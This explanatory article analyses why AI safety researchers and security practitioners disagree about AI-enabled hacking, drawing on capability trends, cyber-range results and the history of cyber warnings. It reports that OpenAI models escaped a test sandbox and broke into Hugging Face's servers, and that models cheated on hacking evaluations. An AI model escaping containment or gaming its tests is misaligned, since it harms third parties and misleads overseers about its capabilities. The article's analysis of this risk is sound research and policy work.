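# Why AI safety researchers and security practitioners disagree about AI cyber risk

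## Who disagrees, and about what

AI models can now find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out long stretches of a break-in with little human help. People who study AI and people who defend computer networks disagree about how much danger this creates, and they did so publicly in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Within a week, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), replied that this was "not a credible warning" (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm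 Expel, thought the idea "far-fetched" (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

AI safety researchers and security practitioners disagree partly about the evidence. Much of the rest of their disagreement comes from answering different questions that seem to be the same one.

### The two communities

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm. They work at AI companies, universities, institutes and organisations that test models. Many trained in machine learning or mathematics, and for most of them hacking is one worry among several. They typically spend their days designing tasks for models, running models on them and comparing the results with those of earlier models. So they treat a test result as strong evidence, and a series of rising results as stronger evidence. They most fear missing a new danger, because data on real attacks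 arrives only after attackers have started using a tool, when it may be too late to prepare.

Security practitioners defend, test or investigate computer systems for a living. They install fixes, read alerts and reconstruct break-ins. Many learned on the job, some of them in government. Among the people in Johnson's article, Matt Tait worked in information security at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Hartman was a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Practitioners are persuaded by traces of what an intruder did on a real network. The NCSC unit that writes official threat assessments draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, according to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Laboratory results can inform those assessments, but alongside much other evidence.

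Practitioners fear false alarms more than missed threats. Participants at a 2025 roundtable, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), said analysts already face more alerts than they can comfortably handle. An hour spent on a threat that never arrives is an hour not spent on one already in the system. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, made roughly this complaint to Johnson. He said businesses should be hardening their systems, but cybersecurity was instead serving as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Neither fear is unreasonable. Someone who sees a small chance of an enormous loss will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while for someone with a fixed staff and a long queue of known flaws, each alarm immediately takes time away from other work.

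The two groups also make different assumptions about who the adversary is. Security practitioners begin with a threat model, which Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) defines as a description of the possible attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. He notes a common (though not universal) convention that "AI safety" covers cases where a model misbehaves without anyone trying to make it do so, and "AI security" covers cases where an attacker provokes the misbehaviour. Safety researchers spend much of their time on the possibility that the model itself does the damage, which has no obvious place in a conventional threat model.

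People drew very different conclusions from an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test, models from the AI company OpenAI got out of their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reported that such episodes made some researchers think it more plausible that an AI system could one day work toward its own agenda. She also quoted Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, who said the agents had done what they were trained to do and that the sandboxes' security was "extremely lax". Misra is an academic, but his view is close to that of Hartman, who told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and watch for odd behaviour, and that the resulting loss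 of speed was a familiar sort of trade-off. Both interpretations can be right, because lax containment explains how the models got out but doesn't settle what more capable models would do in the same position.

Some people and organisations belong to both communities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, which is safety researchers' work. It also worked with the NCSC to write *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers how defenders could use AI to harden systems and detect threats. Rescorla worked on internet security for decades, including on the standard that encrypts most web traffic, before writing his guide to AI risks. Jacob Klein heads threat intelligence, a practitioner's job, at Anthropic.

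### Executives, researchers and officials

People who warn about AI risk speak from different positions, although press coverage often treats "the AI people" as one voice. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, went further and called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. He cited four events from one week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned over safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed with Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. The company published a report on criminal misuse of its models, and Amodei published his essay. But only Amodei runs the company, and Coxon had no obvious motive to advertise an employer he had just left.

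Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the theory that companies invented the worry about AI as marketing by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is a decent reply to the marketing theory, but it has little bearing on cyber risk because its figures concern extinction from any cause involving AI, and people who present papers at AI conferences may know nothing about how intrusions work.

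Executives have products to sell, and their statements should be read with that in mind. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that his company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The claim may be correct, but someone who disagrees with it does not necessarily disagree with safety researchers in general.

Ministers and intelligence chiefs are another group. They draw on advice from both communities, and they speak partly to get others to act. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported an October warning from Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, who wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. In December Britain's spy chief spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks'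 and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (Associated Press, 2026). The NCSC is part of government, but its staff handle incidents, and on most of the questions below it belongs with the practitioners.

### One ransomware attack, from start to finish

An ordinary crime can illustrate most of the terms used in the dispute. Suppose a criminal gang attacks a mid-sized haulage company with ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that only the attackers can restore them, for a price. Security practitioners use the term "attack chain" for the sequence of steps from choosing a target to stealing data or doing damage.

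The gang first needs a way in. The company's staff connect from home through a remote-access device, and its software has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. This one lets an outsider skip the login page. Somebody still has to produce an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. The flaw would be a zero-day if nobody in a position to fix it knew about it, but the manufacturer released a fix five weeks ago. The company has not installed the fix because its two administrators have a few hundred others waiting. They gave this one a fairly low priority during triage, the process of checking reported vulnerabilities and deciding which to fix first.

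A criminal gang can break in with an exploit that anyone can download. Criminals mostly do without zero-days, despite the headlines these attract. Participants told the Federation of American Scientists that phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws are still profitable.

Once inside, the gang does not know which machines matter, where the backups are or whose account controls the rest. One of its tools crashes on an old server, and a password that worked on Monday has changed by Tuesday. After four days the gang has copied the payroll and the customer contracts. It deletes the backups and encrypts the files on a Friday night. Later it will have to bargain with the victim and turn the ransom into money it can spend. Difficulties like these are called operational friction, which covers everything outside technical skill that slows or stops an attack.

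The company could have stopped the attack at several points. An administrator's account logged in at three in the morning, and someone uploaded a large amount of data to an address the company had never dealt with. Detection means noticing such signs in time to act. A defender who had read the right alert on the second day would still have had a hard week, but the company would have avoided the ransom demand. After an attack, investigators share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the fingerprint of the malicious file or the network address that received the upload, so that other companies can search their own systems for signs of the same gang.

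An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps with little human direction. Rescorla explains the mechanism using an assistant that books meetings. A program called a wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model needs a tool, its reply names the one to call. The wrapper runs that tool and passes the output back, and the loop repeats until the model can give a final answer. With a network scanner and a command line in place of the calendar, the same loop can look for the haulage company's backups.

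How much the agent matters depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools already available. If the gang would have succeeded in four days anyway and the agent cuts that to one, the uplift is three days, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole ransom to AI. If a teenager who could never have got past the login page carries out the full attack with AI, the uplift is the full attack. Practitioners have used the term for some time. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI gave attackers uplift in reconnaissance and in social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines.

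Safety researchers try to measure the technical part in advance with capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag exercises, where the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. More elaborate ones use a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. AISI has a range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and a version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. Ranges like this test the intrusion but not the bargaining or the money laundering.

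Another common measure is a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The value of a 50% success rate depends on the setting. A failed run in a test wastes a little computing time, but on the haulage company's network it might set off the alert that ends the attack. But a gang with a thousand possible victims can tolerate failing against five hundred of them.

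### Four questions

The dispute about AI cyber risk contains at least four separate questions:

1. Capability: what can models do?
2. Use: what do attackers do with them?
3. Harm: how much extra damage results?
4. Pace: how fast are the other answers changing?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. A model might complete every existing cyber range while gangs keep using last year's exploits because they still work. Attackers might adopt AI in large numbers and do about as much damage as before, if the tools only replace work they already did by hand. Even if harm is low today, that is compatible with almost any view about next year.

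Much of the September exchange divides along these lines. Amodei based his forecast about pace and harm largely on capability, specifically what OpenAI's agents had managed in July. Guerrero-Saade did not dispute the capability, and told Johnson that the incidents were worth taking seriously. He objected to the next steps in the argument, from an AI that can hack everything to one that controls everything and then kills everyone. Sabin gathered objections from several security professionals but still reported general agreement that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more capable.

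Two people could agree on every fact about capability and use today and still disagree about how much a test result can help them predict damage a year from now. Martin's complaint that the essay did not explain how the attack would work is an example. To a practitioner, a forecast of harm that leaves out the middle of the attack chain barely counts as a forecast. A safety researcher is more likely to think that someone tends to work out the missing steps once the capability exists, and that waiting for that to happen is a mistake.

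Practitioners are also divided. Rescorla thinks AI currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued the same in September, saying that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The journalist Alexander Martin reported Chismon's argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), and added that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

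The NCSC's statements over the following weeks seem inconsistent because they address different questions, the first about the pace of attacks and the second about how attackers were using AI. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, although Alexander Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws coming to light. On 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but none that used new kinds of weakness, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Both statements could be true if attackers were switching to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, or if the reports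 took a few weeks to come in. These explanations have very different implications for harm.

On 1 December the NCSC turned to capability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after news that two models had solved the hardest range AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the advice to organisations as reassessing their risk, exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. A body of practitioners was changing its advice because of a laboratory result, and safety researchers had been urging practitioners to make that kind of inference.

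## How each side reasons about future attacks

An organisation that changes its defences because of a laboratory result is assuming that such results predict future attacks. Safety researchers mostly base this assumption on a trend. Practitioners who don't accept it tend to point to how much has to go right in a real intrusion, and to the many predicted cyber disasters that never happened. Few people write out either argument in full, but the premises aren't hard to reconstruct.

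### The extrapolation argument

The case for expecting much more dangerous AI attackers soon goes roughly like this:

1. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has grown on a measurable trend for years.
2. Hacking draws on the same skills.
3. The trend will probably continue for a while.
4. So whatever stops today's models from carrying out a very serious attack is temporary.

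Most of the evidence for the trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.

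The curve comes from the statistics of exam marking, where a student's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an early attempt to apply METR's method to hacking, starts from the same relationship:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. METR used human completion time, on a logarithmic scale, as the measure of β. The model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the human completion time for a task of that difficulty is the model's time horizon. The times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than a person who already knew the project.

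The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to a January update from METR (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A simple forecast from these two figures puts a one-month horizon in early September 2027. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counted a working month as 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months at 3.6 months each. The 2025 paper extrapolated from the slower trend and put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The one-month mark matters because METR has suggested that a model at that level might be able to do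 catastrophic harm to society, according to the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. The essay's author doubts that the extrapolation will hold.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

The forecast is not very sensitive to an error in its starting figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the November figure were wrong by that much, the forecast would shift by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, and the one-month horizon would arrive between April 2027 and January 2028. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

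The forecast is more sensitive to a change of pace. At the old seven-month rate, the same 2.6 doublings would take about eighteen months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year, the rate that the analysis expected to fade. Progress could also speed up, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as in the past, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

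A single impressive model can make the trend look steeper than it is. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess. The comparison is loose, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

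Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, METR's assumption that every doubling is equally hard fitted fairly well. It is unclear whether it will still fit as horizons approach a month.

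A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR (2026) noted that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and models did badly on them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

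In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between forecasts and real work. He compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released on research work inside the two companies, using an 80% success rate. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. The OpenAI data gave about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the Google data gave about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter. The exact ratios are uncertain because the 26.7 hours was reconstructed from a different index of AI ability and not measured by METR, but even a much smaller gap would be large.

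Someone who trusts the trend might reply that a 133-fold gap is only about seven doublings, so at the current rate real work would lag the benchmark by roughly two years, which is little comfort. That holds only if performance on real work is doubling as fast as performance on benchmarks, and Naam thinks it isn't. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the lag gets longer every month.

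For some kinds of hacking, though, the time horizon understates the danger. METR's explainer notes that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work. An attacker can split the search for a flaw in a large program in much the same way, by giving each agent a different file. Only one agent needs to find something, so the attacker does not need a model with a one-month horizon.

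### Trends measured on hacking itself

The claim that hacking draws on the same skills has fairly direct support, because several groups have measured trends on hacking tasks alone. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months AISI had estimated in November 2025. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

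AISI's time horizons look short beside METR's because they refer to an 80% chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show how much further its ability goes. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which kept results comparable over the years but understated what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

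Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals and found a similar pace. Its doubling times were 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on hacking tasks of about three hours, compared with about twelve hours on METR's software tasks. If both numbers are roughly right, hacking trails general software work by about two doublings, or somewhat less than a year at Lyptus's recent rate. The forecast of September 2027 for software would then become around summer 2028 for hacking, though this adjustment is very rough because the twelve-hour figure is noisy.

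In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks also rose, from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025, a model first completed tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience.

Attackers also have to get hold of the models. The best ones usually belong to companies that monitor their customers and can cut them off, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In July 2026 AISI found that the most capable open-weight model trailed the leading closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's earlier internal tests. So keeping a dangerous model private would give defenders little more than a few months to prepare.

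All of this evidence supports the view that models are quickly getting better at hacking. AISI said its trend could not show how well models would hack defended systems in the real world, and most practitioners' objections start from that limitation.

### The friction argument

The practitioners' argument also has a fairly simple structure:

1. An attack needs many different steps, and failure at any of them can end it.
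2. Existing methods already pay, so most attackers have little reason to replace them.
3. Defenders watch their networks and respond to what they see.
4. For more than thirty years, people have predicted cyber catastrophe from what was technically possible, and they have been wrong.
5. So actual damage will rise much less, and much later, than test results suggest.

Security practitioners have standard ways of dividing an attack into steps. The Federation of American Scientists describes the best-known one, the Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages, in which an attacker studies the target, prepares an exploit, delivers it, triggers it, installs malicious software, sets up remote control and carries out the attack's goal. The stages require different skills, so a model that writes superb exploits may still be detected when its malicious software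 starts communicating with the attacker.

This point is stronger when AI's abilities are narrow. It was very strong when models could write code but not use it. It is weaker now that agents can carry out whole attacks in simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that two models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-secured simulated network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

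The argument about money comes from observing criminals. One participant at the Federation's 2025 roundtable said that bad actors make plenty of money without AI, and that rational people don't build new tools when the ones they have are working. This is persuasive about established gangs, but less so about someone who could not previously carry out an attack, since that person doesn't already have tools that work. The argument also relies on AI being something attackers have to build. When an agent can do the job after a few lines of instruction, even an established gang can try it with very little effort.

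Defenders would improve their security as losses grew. Companies neglect security partly because breaches have so far cost them less than prevention would, and if breaches became far more expensive, much of the work they have postponed would look worthwhile. A forecast that raises attackers' skill but holds defence constant will therefore overestimate the losses. The size of the error depends on how fast defenders can act, and a company with a few hundred fixes waiting may not be able to act fast.

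### Thirty years of warnings

People have been warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since the early 1990s. Tom Johansmeyer retold part of the history in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, giving his own view, not the institute's. In 1993, when few people had an internet connection, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts at the RAND Corporation, wrote that cyberwar was coming. Almost twenty years later, the scholar Thomas Rid answered that cyberwar had never happened, was not happening and probably never would. Johansmeyer added that the results of Russia's cyber operations in its war against Ukraine had been disappointing.

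He thinks AI is going the same way, and he warns against premature "securitisation", or treating an issue as a security emergency before the evidence justifies it. He argues that such alarm competes for attention and money with problems that already hurt people, such as food security, natural disasters and Russian aggression. It could also lead to unnecessary escalation between states, especially if governments turn to deterrence, as he believes they mistakenly did with cyber. Once established, the fear may take decades to undo. He recommends that governments examine concrete scenarios and their effects, with the history of cyberwar in mind.

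Johansmeyer also treats "could" and "may" in warnings about AI as a sign of missing evidence. He is right that people often use these words when they lack evidence, but any forecast about something new needs them, including forecasts that come true. His commentary dates from soon after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, so it predates nearly all the test results that now worry safety researchers.

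Forecasters repeatedly concluded that because someone could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, someone would. They were wrong often enough that anyone who reasons the same way today needs to explain what has changed. Whether AI is such a change depends on why the predicted catastrophes never happened.

Catastrophic cyberattacks may not have happened because those able to cause them didn't want to. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argued that a cyberwar would break out only if a foreign power thought it could stand up to conventional American military force. Better hacking tools don't change that calculation, so if this explanation is right, AI should make little difference to the risk of catastrophe. Alternatively, many people may have wanted to cause great damage but lacked the skill, in which case AI removes the obstacle that stopped them. Both explanations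 are probably true of different groups. States have had the skill and held back, while some criminals and extremists may have wanted to attack but lacked the skill. The record of failed warnings is therefore good evidence about states and much weaker evidence about everyone else. It also has little bearing on an AI system that acts without anyone's instructions, because deterrence works on people who fear retaliation.

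Attacks can also do serious damage without being catastrophic. NotPetya, malicious software that a state released in 2017, spread by itself through companies around the world, and may well have spread further than its makers intended. The Federation's report puts the damage at about $10 billion. That was not a Pearl Harbor, but a few such attacks each year would be a serious change, and someone who looks only for a single catastrophic attack could miss it.

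Oliver Stephenson, who wrote background papers for the roundtable, has seen the same disagreement in other fields. AI researchers expect a revolution, specialists point to persistent complications in their subject, and either side can be wrong. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need them. In 1997 an astrophysicist thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best human Go players, but it took about two decades.

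### A six-step attack

A simple model can show where the two sides' arguments differ. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the gang that robbed the haulage company gives the job to an AI agent, which has to break into the network, map it, take over an administrator's account, copy the data, delete the backups and encrypt the files. At the start, each step has a 50% chance of success, independently of the other steps.

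| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 50%, one try | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| One step becomes certain, the other five stay at 50% | 0.5⁵ | 3.1% |
| All six steps rise to 90% | 0.9⁶ | 53% |
| Six steps at 50%, up to three unnoticed tries at each step | (1 − 0.5³)⁶ | 45% |
| Six steps at 50%; defenders catch 30% of tries, and the agent starts again after any other failure | 0.0156 / (0.0156 + 0.30) | 5% |
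| The same, with all six steps at 90% | 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.30) | 64% |
| Six steps at 50%, one try at each of 100 separate targets | 1 − (1 − 0.0156)¹⁰⁰ | 79% for at least one |

Suppose an attack has six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack works about 1.6% of the time. Perfecting one step doubles that to only about 3%, so a practitioner can reasonably be unconcerned when AI becomes excellent at writing exploits. A safety researcher would object that general-purpose models rarely improve at only one thing. If every step improves from 50% to 90%, the whole attack works about 53% of the time, which is 34 times as often.

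Because the chances of completing each step multiply, the improvement is also uneven. If each step of a six-step attack works 70% of the time, the whole attack works about 12% of the time. If models improved steadily, people watching real networks would see very few successful attacks for a long while, then a great many fairly quickly. Both arguments predict few incidents early in that period, so a lack of incidents then isn't evidence for one over the other.

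Detection strongly favours the practitioners' view, at least for an attacker who has to keep returning to the same network. Each try succeeds, gets caught or fails unnoticed. The agent starts again after an unnoticed failure, so its chance of eventually succeeding depends only on the ratio of success to capture. If each try has a 1.6% chance of success and a 30% chance of capture, the defenders nearly always win. But the 30% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If defenders caught only 3% of tries, the agent would eventually succeed about a third of the time.

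A gang with many possible victims has a large advantage over a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry. The same AI agent could therefore be a serious problem for small businesses as a group but almost no problem for any one well-monitored organisation. Defenders can reduce the gang's advantage by sharing indicators of compromise, because a failed attack on one company then makes the next company harder to attack.

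The 79% figure also depends on the hundred attempts being independent, which they probably wouldn't be. METR's explainer reports that, on tasks close to the limit of its ability, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, rather than succeeding at random half the time. An agent that fails at one company may therefore fail at the next for the same reason. If a single obstacle stopped it everywhere, a hundred attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one, which has a 1.6% chance, so the true figure lies somewhere between 1.6% and 79%. Repeated tries at the same step would also help less than the table suggests.

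Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the risk of catastrophe, because they make it more likely that many attacks succeed together. Suppose an attacker wants to disable ten particular electricity companies at once and has a 64% chance against each. If the ten attacks are independent, the chance that all of them work is about 1%. If all ten companies rely on the same software and the attacker finds a flaw in it, the chance could come close to 64%. An attacker who can get past the companies' common defences therefore threatens all ten at once, although those defences would stop a less capable attacker at every company.

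Better tests could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Testers can use a cyber range to measure the success rate at each step, but they cannot measure the chance of detection if nobody is defending the range. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

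## What controlled hacking tests show

Most published hacking tests have not included a defender. Testers give a model a target, let it work for some hours and check whether it obtained what they asked for. How well the result applies to a real company depends on how the testers set up the test.

### How testers build an evaluation

Testers have to choose a task, the tools the model may use, a computing budget, the number of attempts and a rule for scoring. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and a command line on which it could issue up to 30 commands. It succeeded if the hidden flag appeared in its commands, their output or its replies. It solved 11 of the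 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. Many failures were mundane, such as mistyping a command's options or trying small variations on an approach that wasn't working.

Thirty commands is a tight limit. AISI now allows 50 million tokens for each attempt at its harder challenges, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked for more than a day and could run up to 64 subagents (helper agents) at once. Scores from 2025 and 2026 therefore come from tests with different limits as well as different models.

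The tests differ in their scoring rules as well as their budgets. In two of the tests OpenAI used, a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits. ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate achievements. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no credit unless the model runs its own code on the target. A model that always got most of the way to that point, but no further, would score well on ExploitBench and get zero on ExploitGym.

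ExploitGym also uses a second AI model to check that the exploit relied on the intended flaw, because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face that month, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Capture-the-flag tests

AISI has 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task in the expert tier. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-tier tasks, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

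These tasks mostly test one skill at a time. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, explains that this can mislead because models often write code or analyse a network well on request, then fail when they have to put such tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says that the limits of capture-the-flag tests inspired the institute's move to cyber ranges.

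### Attacks on a simulated company

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, has about twenty machines in four separate zones. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Security practitioners helped build the tests that other practitioners distrust. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped design and build AISI's ranges, according to AISI's testimonial in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

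| Model | Results reported in 2026 | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later count | May | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5's result as a sign that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. That may be right, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison. In April it was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

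In April Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the test did not measure its skill at attacking the industrial equipment. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In July AISI said that its ranges still lacked all three. Some practitioners were unenthusiastic about the spring results. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post on the blog of the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) expected the enthusiasm to give way to a "sobering reality check", as it had with earlier uses of machine learning in security.

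### The models of autumn 2026

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for hacking. The rating applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had stopped using its own capture-the-flag tests by then because models had become too good at them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

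| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long operations with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware, no planted flaws | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

Astra's scores fall as the tests become more realistic, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A practitioner could reasonably stress these results. A safety researcher would be more likely to compare the two columns, because scores on the two most realistic kinds of test more than doubled from one model to the next. Evasion hardly changed, although it's the skill that matters most to anyone relying on detection.

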